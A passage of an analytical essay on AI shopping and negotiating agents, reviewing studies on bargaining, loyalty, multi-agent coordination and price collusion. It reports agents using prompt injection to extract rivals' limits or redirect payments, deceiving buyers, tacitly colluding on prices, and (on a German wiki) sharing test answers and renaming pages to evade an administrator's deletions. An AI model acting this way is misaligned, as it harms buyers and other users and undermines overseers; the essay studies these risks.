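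A duty to admit agents should fall on the few companies that are hard to avoid, especially those that run competing agents. Such a company could still set conditions on security, identity and the number of requests, but would have to apply the same conditions to its own agent. A small shop could stay free to turn agents away, because its customers can easily go elsewhere. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill on access, gatekeepers and nondiscrimination. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes the bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

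### One pushchair, a million prices and 500 tickets

An agent that buys one pushchair gives a shop little reason to refuse. The buyer could have bought it without the agent, the agent opens perhaps a few dozen pages, and the shop makes a sale. If the agent identifies itself and the buyer approves the payment, the shop's remaining reasons to refuse are mainly that it wants to show advertisements and keep the customer to itself. Those reasons may justify a fee, but if a company as large as Amazon bans agents because of them, the ban deserves a regulator's attention.

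An agent that compares a million prices is a different case. At 100 pages a second, it would take just under three hours, and the shop might not sell anything. A family choosing a pushchair doesn't need that many prices, so the agent is probably working for a competitor or a company building a database. Under *hiQ*, reading public prices is unlikely to break the CFAA, but the shop can limit the rate of requests and enforce its terms.

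The shop shouldn't be able to block price comparison altogether, since comparison is one of the main ways agents could save people money. Shops with high prices have as much reason to block it now as the music shops that shut out BargainFinder had then. A regularly updated price list would give agents most of what they need at much lower cost to the shop.

A million price lookups can also be innocent, as when a million Muse users each ask about one pushchair. Meta could reduce the load on the shop's servers by saving each answer and reusing it for the next person who asks. But Meta would then be building its own record of the shop's prices from visits made for its users, which comes close to the conduct that would lose it protection under Wu's test. Reusing answers would therefore reduce that load but raise more doubt about whether the agent is acting for the user or for Meta.

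An agent that buys 500 concert tickets may serve its user perfectly and so pass Wu's test, but it harms other fans. The right to use any tool doesn't help the buyer, because it covers only what people may do themselves. If the limit is four tickets each, a person may not buy 500 by hand either. Since 2016, the US BOTS Act has also forbidden people to use technical means to get around ticket sellers' purchase limits.

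Goldman recalls a 2007 case about Hannah Montana concert tickets. The facts remain murky, but as Goldman understands them, a company called RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and routed their requests through many network addresses to avoid being blocked. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several grounds. Under the reasoning of the August ruling, the brokers rather than RMG might have been the ones accessing Ticketmaster's computers. Goldman asks whether Ticketmaster should then have pursued only the brokers, or whether its victory means that Amazon could still beat Perplexity on other grounds.

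Even with a limit of four tickets per person, 10,000 fans could each send an agent to buy four, and the agents might take every ticket before anyone without an agent had finished typing a card number. The seller could ban agents, but it would catch only those it recognised. Or it could let people register over a whole day and then draw lots, so that speed made no difference, though it would still have to make sure that each entry came from a different person.

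## What happens when agents bargain with each other

Once the marketplace admits the buyer's agent, the agent still has to agree on a price with the seller's agent. How well it represents the buyer depends on three things:

- the price it obtains, compared with the lowest price the seller would have taken
- whether it keeps to the buyer's limits, such as a maximum of $150 and delivery by Friday
- its loyalty, which means that it pursues the buyer's interests rather than those of the seller or the company that runs the agent

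An agent can do well by one measure and badly by another. If it pays $149, it has kept to the limit but may have bargained poorly. If it pays $110 to a seller who gives the agent's maker a commission, when another seller was asking $100 for the same pushchair, the price looks good but the agent has been disloyal.

### The $60 at stake

Suppose the seller would take as little as $90 and the buyer would pay as much as $150. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they have $60 to divide. At $130, the seller gains $40 and the buyer gains $20. Neither agent knows the other's limit, so each has to guess how hard it can push. If either pushes too hard, the sale falls through and neither side gains anything.

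Agents can also increase the total gain from a deal by adding items to it. If a rain cover is worth $20 to the buyer and $5 to the seller, adding it for $12 leaves the buyer $8 better off and the seller $7 better off.

A buyer's agent can often save more by comparing sellers than by haggling with one. Suppose several people offer the same pushchair at fixed prices, spread evenly at random between $90 and $150. An agent that takes the first offer pays $120 on average. The lowest of *n* offers averages

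90 + 60 / (*n* + 1)

dollars, because *n* random prices split the range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size, and the lowest price lies one gap above $90. The best of five offers therefore costs $100 on average. The second offer saves $10, the third another $5 and the fifth only $2, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

### What a stronger model is worth

The best evidence involving real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and Anthropic gave each of them $100. For a week, their agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee the same snowboard that person already owned. The employees then brought in the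 goods and exchanged them.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. Participants carried out the deals from only one copy, in which every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In two others, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, which allowed Anthropic to compare the models. The same item sold for $2.68 more when the seller's agent ran on Opus, and for $2.45 less when the buyer's agent did. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

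People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. That split could easily arise by chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference. These people also saw both sets of results side by side, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one.

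The participants were volunteers who traded with colleagues, mostly for small sums, using money from Anthropic. Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits if people believe that the better one gets better deals. It acknowledges that part of the price difference may have arisen because Opus agents found more eager trading partners.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in a simulation. Nine models bargained over 50 real products in electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Three weak models paid 1% to 2% more when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bargained with itself. As sellers, the weak models received 7% to 14% less.

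Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes that 14% as lost profit, but the researchers compared sale prices, so the sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger share. The comparison used only 39 cases, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so the results mostly reflect property sales.

### Budgets that agents break or give away

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether agents kept to budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini agreed to pay more than their budget in 0.4% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In Stanford HAI's example, an agent with $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone agreed to pay $900.

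All these failures happened when the budget was below the retail price. Sometimes the buyer's agent should have walked away because no acceptable deal existed, but it bought the product anyway. Sellers' agents also sold goods below cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases.

Many agents with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, though the researchers had told them not to unless necessary. Some then paid more than the retail price. One Opus agent in Project Deal also said it had up to $100 for a bike, but it paid only $65.

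Agents with the largest budgets also won discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than agents with the smallest budgets did. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent that keeps to a small budget can only accept low prices. But agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible.

A payment mandate can stop an agent from spending more than $150, but not from paying $150 for a pushchair it could have bought for $100. The buyer could authorise $150 in the mandate and give the model a budget of $120. The model can't reveal the higher limit if the software keeps the mandate from it. But the agent has to come back to the buyer if every seller wants more than $120, and someone else may buy the pushchair in the meantime.

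### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how agents choose between sellers. In their simulated market, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that lacked even one of these was worth nothing to the customer. Otherwise, the customer's gain was the value of the purchase minus its price.

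When the researchers gave agents the three best matches to start with, several models came close to the best possible result, partly by asking the businesses' agents about prices and amenities. A shopper might otherwise have to phone for these details.

The agents rarely waited to compare offers. Every model that could reliably complete a purchase accepted its first offer 60% to 100% of the time. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary of the research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer in 93.3% of cases and the third in 6.7%. These percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 choices in each test. Even with so few choices, chance is very unlikely to produce a preference as strong as Claude's.

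Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real agents behaved this way, sellers would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices. It is less clear how much the customers lost. The three businesses were identical in a related test of list order. If they were identical in this test too, the agents lost nothing by choosing the first, though they couldn't have known that without looking at the others. With the pushchairs, where prices differ, taking the first offer instead of waiting for five would cost the buyer an extra $20 on average.

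More choice didn't help the agents either. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning), but only 4% with GPT-4o. Some agents contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. These agents didn't meet the pushchair formula's assumption that an agent can compare any number of offers without making mistakes.

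A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting offers for an hour and then showing them all at once. The software around the buyer's model could do the same even if the marketplace doesn't.

### Friendliness and tricks

For a competition in February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results from 278 participants and 180,098 negotiations. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. All ran on the same model, so differences in their results came from their instructions. Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and self-interest.

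Warm agents did better overall because they reached more agreements. They asked more questions and thanked the other side more often. But when they made a deal on a rental or a job, the terms were slightly worse for them. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal but failed to reach one more often.

The participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may simply have written better instructions in other ways. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may also matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it needs a deal.

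In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the competition's result, since Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes, while the competitors spent days refining their instructions.

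The agent that won the best terms in the competition cheated by using prompt injection to make other agents reveal what they would accept. When they offered anything worse, it asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question popularised by the negotiator Chris Voss. Its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of agents, so it didn't win overall. A bad rating would deter such an agent only on a marketplace where it, or whoever it acts for, has a reputation to protect.

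Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about rivals or prompt injections in their descriptions. Prompt injections could redirect every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations. A seller's agent that talks to a buyer's agent is harder to defend against than a fixed description, because it can see which attempt failed and try another.

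### What newer models change

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the best test of later ones, with 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. The agents negotiated a wholesale contract, and only the buyer knew the level of demand.

Newer models keep to limits better if they are also strong. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. However, the agents had formulas for calculating their profit, which real buyers don't supply. Liang and Xu also didn't test whether agents exceed a budget, which is a slightly different mistake from accepting a losing contract.

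Stronger models got better prices when both agents ran on models from the same company, but between companies, the maker often mattered more than the model's strength. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share of the gain averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. In the pushchair sale, where $60 was at stake, those shares would give prices of $126, $120 and $108. When selling to other companies' models, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gain. A buyer therefore can't rely on general test scores to pick the best negotiator.

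How the agents split the gain depended far more on how patient each was told to be than on how capable its model was. A buyer who needs a pushchair by Friday could tell their agent to bargain as if there were no deadline. But if the seller also tells their agent to be patient, the advantage cancels out and both may wait longer for a deal.

No one seems to have directly repeated Microsoft's first-offer test on models from 2026, but related habits persist. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) finds that advanced models acting as sellers focus on the bids they already have instead of looking for better buyers, and that special training helps. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market pulled even the other side's opening offers towards it. So if the seller's agent opens at $165, the buyer's agent may reply with a higher offer than it otherwise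 would.

Showing offers side by side should help newer models, though not all. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose between hotels and swapped the hotels' order to see whether the choice changed. Five small models took the first hotel at least 88% of the time. The others, including GPT-5.4, gave more weight to what the hotels offered.

The competition's finding about warmth is the least certain to hold, because it comes from one model in early 2025. A newer model might be less swayed by thanks and compliments, or less likely to end negotiations with a rude opponent.

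### Deals that complete when they shouldn't

A marketplace normally counts a sale as successful when the buyer and seller both confirm it. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such sales also followed the agents' instructions. The researchers simulated three second-hand markets, each with 100 agents trading for 30 days. Then they copied each market, put a different model in charge of 20 of the agents and let trading continue for a week. They tested five models this way, four from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek.

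The instructions told agents to list only what they owned, describe it truthfully and keep personal information private. The researchers looked for six kinds of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a sale too early, for example before delivery
- sharing personal details or moving the deal off the platform
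- making false claims about reputation

About 70% of agreed deals went through, not counting those a buyer would have rejected after inspecting the goods. Nearly two in five of these involved at least one failure by a tested agent. Some failures were minor, such as sending a photograph without the privacy setting. Others could cost a user money. For example, if a buyer's agent confirms on Wednesday that it has received a pushchair due on Friday, the buyer may lose the right to withhold payment if a wheel turns out to be cracked.

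All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. When the researchers gave agents sales targets and deadlines, these attempts rose from 71 to 107, although nobody told them to break a rule. A marketplace could prevent much of this by reserving an item as soon as the seller accepts an offer. The simulated platform deliberately didn't do this.

The researchers also told some agents to exploit other traders. The table shows the share of sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed.

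| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

GPT-5.4 most faithfully followed the instructions of the people it acted for here, which made it the most dangerous model for everyone else. Cheating raised average earnings from $20 to $33 a week per agent. When the researchers assumed that buyers who inspected the goods would notice the problem and refuse to pay, cheating raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. Honest inspection therefore removes most of the gain from cheating, but it works only when people meet in person. A buyer who has a pushchair delivered needs the payment held until the pushchair arrives.

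BazaarBench doesn't measure whether agents exceeded their budgets, so it can't show whether the newest models still do. It also uses another model to judge some of the failures, and no human buyers or sellers took part.

### Do unequal agents make people less equal?

If stronger agents get better deals, people who can afford them may save money on every purchase, while people with cheap ones keep losing a little. Project Deal suggests that the losers might never find out, and so have no reason to switch to a better agent. Zhu and colleagues give the example of shoppers who use a small model on their phone to bargain with merchants that use large models in the cloud. Large companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026).

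A cheap model may also spend more freely. In Kireyev's hotel test, at a typical price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay an extra $107 for one more point in a hotel's review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay an extra $500.

People already bargain unequally without agents. Some enjoy haggling, while others find it embarrassing and pay the asking price. Even a mediocre agent could help people who don't haggle. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several advanced models gained similar totals in the same bargaining games. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a study in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, but got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

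Bargaining through agents doesn't necessarily remove the differences between people. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and colleagues, who gave everyone the same model and let them write their own instructions. Differences between the people persisted and grew. People who bargain badly may also write poor instructions for their agents.

Good agents could plausibly become cheap, since a small new model often matches a large old one. But this would get a buyer better deals only if the buyer's agent improved more than the shop's, because bargaining depends on how the two agents compare.

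However, extra intelligence should matter less once competent agents are cheap. In the standard economic model of bargaining by alternating offers, two perfectly rational sides divide the gain according to how patient they are, and more intelligence brings no further advantage. Inequality would remain between people who can wait and people who can't. A family that needs a pushchair this week is in a weaker position than one that can wait a month, whatever model it uses.

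For most shopping, I expect competition between sellers to matter more than the quality of the buyer's agent. An agent needs little skill to reliably pick the lowest of five fixed prices, and one that does so without ever haggling pays $100 for the pushchair on average.

The danger is greater when one side has no one else to deal with, as when a tenant negotiates with a landlord or a small supplier with Walmart. In Zhu and colleagues' test, weak agents lost much more as sellers than as buyers, so small suppliers may be at greater risk than shoppers.

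*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* explores a different arrangement, in which one neutral model learns both sides' interests. In the pushchair example, a model given both limits could identify that a deal was possible and propose $120. Neither side would need a better agent than the other. But each would have a reason to misstate its limit, and both would have to trust whoever ran the model.

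### When the agent's maker earns from the seller

Loyalty is the hardest of the three measures to check. Consumer Reports notes in *Takeaways from "The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce" Webinar* that software can record identity and consent, while loyalty "remains undefined".

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly tells its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user gets the right item within the budget and may be happy with it. But under the law of agency, the benefits of an agent's work belong to the principal, so the user has still been harmed. The paper concludes that agents should be loyal to their principals except where that would break the law, an exception that would cover the dishonest sellers in BazaarBench.

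Suppose the seller asking $110 for the pushchair pays the agent's maker a 5% commission, and the seller asking $100 pays nothing. If the agent chooses the $110 pushchair, its maker earns $5.50 and the buyer pays $10 more, but the purchase still passes every check in the mandate.

A commission can weaken an agent's bargaining even if every seller pays the same rate. At 5%, the agent's maker loses 50 cents for every $10 the agent saves the buyer, and also pays to run the model for longer. A flat fee for each purchase removes the reason to prefer a high price, but the maker still earns nothing if the agent sensibly advises the buyer to wait. A subscription avoids both problems, but people who can't afford one may be left with agents that sellers pay for.

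There is some evidence that paid recommendations work on people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted sponsored e-books persuaded many more people to choose them than ordinary placement in search results did. When participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead, the groups' choices didn't differ significantly, so the experiments didn't establish that the chatbot left people less satisfied.

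*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that harm isn't the right test. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first, and a conflict of interest is a breach of loyalty even if no one loses by it. Correcting one biased recommendation doesn't remove the conflict, because the company still has the same interest and still controls the agent.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) says that a fiduciary agent should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse the task. Disclosure is the easiest option for companies and probably the least useful to buyers. People delegate shopping to avoid checking each choice, so they would approve a notice about commissions without reading it.

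Keeping the two roles apart is more promising. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a buyer's assistant should not become a merchant's "commission engine". Merchants that want a salesperson should run their own agent and say openly whom it works for. The pushchair sale already works this way, with one agent for each side.

The separation is weaker if the same company runs both agents. The company would then have both the seller's minimum of $90 and the buyer's maximum of $150, and could set the price wherever it earned the most. In many places, an estate agent may act for both sides only if both knowingly agree. A similar rule for AI agents would also have to prevent each agent from seeing the other side's limits.

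Advertising could bring the conflict back in another form. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) discusses a scheme in which websites would share advertising revenue with companies whose agents pass the ads on to users. The scheme might help pay for the pages agents read, but it would also give those companies a reason to show users things they didn't ask for.

Outsiders could test loyalty much as Kireyev tests preferences. They would offer an agent pairs of identical pushchairs at the same price, one from a seller that pays the agent's maker and one from a seller that doesn't, and vary the order. A loyal agent would choose each seller about half the time. The testers could then raise the paying seller's price and see how much extra of its principal's money the agent would spend.

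## What happens when very many agents act at once

Suppose the buyer's agent finds the best pushchair for the money, keeps to its mandate and bargains loyally. That evening, thousands of other agents do the same for other parents, and many of them pick the same pushchair. Most of the parents go without, even though each agent served its parent well.

Testing one agent at a time can't reveal this kind of problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly deal with one another.

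### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to reach it because their actions don't fit together. The researchers trained one model on American rules for making way for an ambulance, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. On the pushchair errand, both parents might send an agent and end up with two pushchairs.

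Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them and no worse for the others, even if none of the agents is hostile. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but other diners find the restaurants full. If every assistant did this, even the assistants' users would struggle to get a table.

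Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. Around 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found a 28% rise in margins in places with two competing stations. A margin is the gap between the wholesale price and the price at the pump, so drivers' bills rose by much less than 28%. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, adds that the same research found that margins rose when both stations had the software but not when only one did.

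As agents improve, those with the same goal should miscoordinate less, because they can tell one another their plans. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its principal's interests at other people's expense.

### One hundred agents and two sellers

Suppose 100 agents each want one pushchair, and two sellers have 50 each. The pushchairs are almost identical, but the first seller has a slightly better rating. Every agent places one order, and all the orders arrive at once.

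| How the agents choose | Buyers who get a pushchair |
|---|---|
| All follow the same ranking | 50 |
| 60 follow the ranking and 40 choose at random | about 70 |
| 20 follow the ranking and 80 choose at random | about 90 |
| All choose at random | about 96 |
| An allocator divides them between the sellers | 100 |

If the agents choose at random, slightly fewer than 100 get a pushchair, because they rarely split exactly in half between the two sellers. If 54 choose the first seller, four of them go without, and the second seller has four pushchairs left over. The number choosing the first seller has a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, and it differs from 50 by about 4 on average.

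So tossing a coin works nearly as well as an allocator, and the agents don't have to communicate. But an agent told to find the best pushchair has no obvious reason to toss one. It might expect a crowd at the first seller and choose the second. If all 100 agents run on the same model and reason in the same way, they will all switch and crowd the second seller instead.

The top row of the table shows a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because 50 more buyers could have had a pushchair without leaving anyone worse off. It is also the outcome that becomes more likely when many agents run on the same model and share its tendencies.

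In ordinary shopping, this kind of crowding does little harm. The first seller rejects 50 orders, the agents try the second seller, and everyone has a pushchair a few seconds later. It matters more when agents get only one attempt, such as when several campsites release their summer places at nine o'clock on the same morning. It also matters when a seller takes more orders than it can fill, because the buyers may not find out until the second seller has sold out too.

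### Cheap searches and cheap requests

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has costs besides the price of the goods, because someone has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost.

Agents would then take over work that people now do themselves or pay an estate agent or broker to do. They would also make it worthwhile to try things that people don't bother with today. Few people would spend three hours to save $20 on a pushchair, but an agent can ask dozens of sellers for a price and keep checking for weeks. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents starting to negotiate in January 2026 over rentals for summer 2027. If agents reliably found the best value, sellers would have more reason to improve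 their products and less reason to spend money on persuasion.

The economists don't assume that prices would fall. Price differences between shops persisted on the early internet, although many of their colleagues had expected them to disappear. Some shops made their prices harder to compare. Better search also helped people find the product that suited them, and sellers could charge more for it.

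The larger difficulty is that a request takes almost no money or effort to send, but somebody may still have to spend time answering it. Shahidi and colleagues cite a 2025 newspaper report that many employers were receiving several times as many job applications as in earlier years.

Suppose, for example, that a job is worth $1,000 more to each applicant than their next best option, and each of the *N* applicants has the same chance of getting it. Applying is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $1,000 / *N*.

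| | Written by hand | Sent by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one application | $20 | $1 |
| Applications worth sending | 50 | 1,000 |
| Applicants' total cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each application now takes a twentieth of the effort, but applicants as a group have saved nothing, and the employer has 950 more applications to read. Real applicants differ, so a larger pool may include a better candidate, but that candidate may also be harder to spot. Employers used to be able to treat a letter that took an hour to write as a sign that its author wanted the job, but they can learn very little from a thousand polished letters written by agents.

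The employer can have its own agent read the letters. This saves time but doesn't restore the lost information.

Some people who receive such requests have already changed their rules. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for reports of security flaws after receiving a flood of worthless ones, many written with AI. This is equivalent to removing the $1,000 prize in the example instead of making it more expensive to apply.

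### Pricing agents that don't undercut each other

In the last section's example, an agent that compared five sellers paid $100 on average, because the sellers had set their prices independently. If all five have settled on $140, comparing them saves nothing.

Sellers who agree by message to keep prices high have formed an ordinary cartel. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects that if it cuts its prices, the others will cut theirs too.

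Lee's simulated market shows why sellers are strongly tempted to cut prices. Four sellers offer similar products that cost them 1.00 each. If they compete, the price settles at about 1.33, where no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. A monopolist who owned all four would charge about 2.05 and earn 0.20 per product each round instead of 0.08. But if one seller drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns only 0.08. Undercutting is therefore very profitable for one round, but it stops being profitable if the others respond.

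Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can keep prices high in a market like this without instructions to do so. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the experiment. Two GPT-4 agents, instructed to maximise long-run profit, set prices for 300 rounds. They couldn't communicate, but each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. Prices rose above the competitive level, and they rose further when the instructions stressed protecting profits than when the instructions mentioned that a lower price brings more sales.

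Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents priced as they did. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again from that point. The agent then set higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

The effect varies between models. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-protecting instructions and 29% of runs with the other instructions. Prices seldom reached the monopoly level.

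In October 2026, Lee compared four companies' cheapest models, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The right-hand column of the table shows the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured.

| Models setting the four prices | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
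| GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

In most runs, the prices set by GPT-5 Nano's sellers drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which was bad for sellers and buyers alike. The model's negative score therefore doesn't mean that its sellers competed.

Shared habits may help identical sellers settle on a price. A Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and a Claude seller opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases. Sellers that start at the same price don't need to communicate to find a price they can all keep.

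The evidence that using different models solves the problem is weak. Across all combinations, Lee found no significant difference between mixed markets and markets with a single model. The market with one seller of each kind was much more competitive, but by Lee's main test that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that sellers with different degrees of patience colluded less. But pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen collusion, because the large one set a high price and the small one followed.

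In Lee's markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek when it shared a market with them, because they charged a few cents less. A regulator that pursued only the seller with the highest price could miss the one that earned the most.

The software around the model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a harsher market, where goods were identical and the cheapest seller got every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price each round could still keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, and updated a set of possible prices from time to time, moved towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an inspector would have to examine this set-up as well as the model and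 its instructions.

All these markets are simulations, mostly with small or older models. They show that language models can keep prices high without an agreement, but not how often agents working for real shops do this. The data from German petrol stations is better evidence that pricing software can raise the prices people pay, though that software didn't use language models.

### Moltbook and the German wiki

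Agents have also gathered outside market experiments. The best-known example is Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in January 2026. Agents post and comment there, and people are meant only to watch. Posts in which agents appeared to found a religion or complain about their owners attracted a lot of attention.

Those posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, because a person sets up each agent and can tell it what to write. In February the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered on the site, an average of nearly 90 each. The site also had no way to distinguish an agent from a person using a script.

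DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers, is more informative because nobody built it for agents. According to Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, it had received about ten edits in 20 years. On May 11, 2026, automated accounts began adding pages. By mid-June, agents that had to answer timed questions by searching the web were leaving answers on the wiki for other agents. Fortune (2026) reports that they used the site as a message board for about two months.

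Reuters reports that Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the web in late August for signs of unauthorised activity and found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a wiki. At the peak, the agents were creating about 400 pages a day and the wiki's administrator was deleting about 100. The administrator worked through the pages alphabetically, so some agents began giving their pages names that started with "ZZZ" to have them deleted last.

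Many of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own when the report appeared in early September, according to Lacsina. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to an earlier incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But OpenAI's own report on that incident described similar behaviour. Agents that were supposed to work independently had set up makeshift message boards and divided the work among themselves.

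People were partly responsible for what happened on the wiki, since they chose the questions, set the time limits and gave the agents access to the web. The agents' full instructions can't be known from the edits alone. But nothing the researchers reported suggests that anyone told the agents to use this wiki or to dodge its administrator, so the case for unprompted cooperation is much stronger here than on Moltbook. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more such sites, so this probably wasn't a unique event.

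This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because the agents cooperated on a test they were supposed to take separately. The administrator also received a flood of requests that each took little effort to send. The wiki shows what many agents with the same task can do, but it isn't evidence of how Muse or dots usually behave, because these agents were taking tests rather than running errands for customers.

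### Fees, limits and allocators

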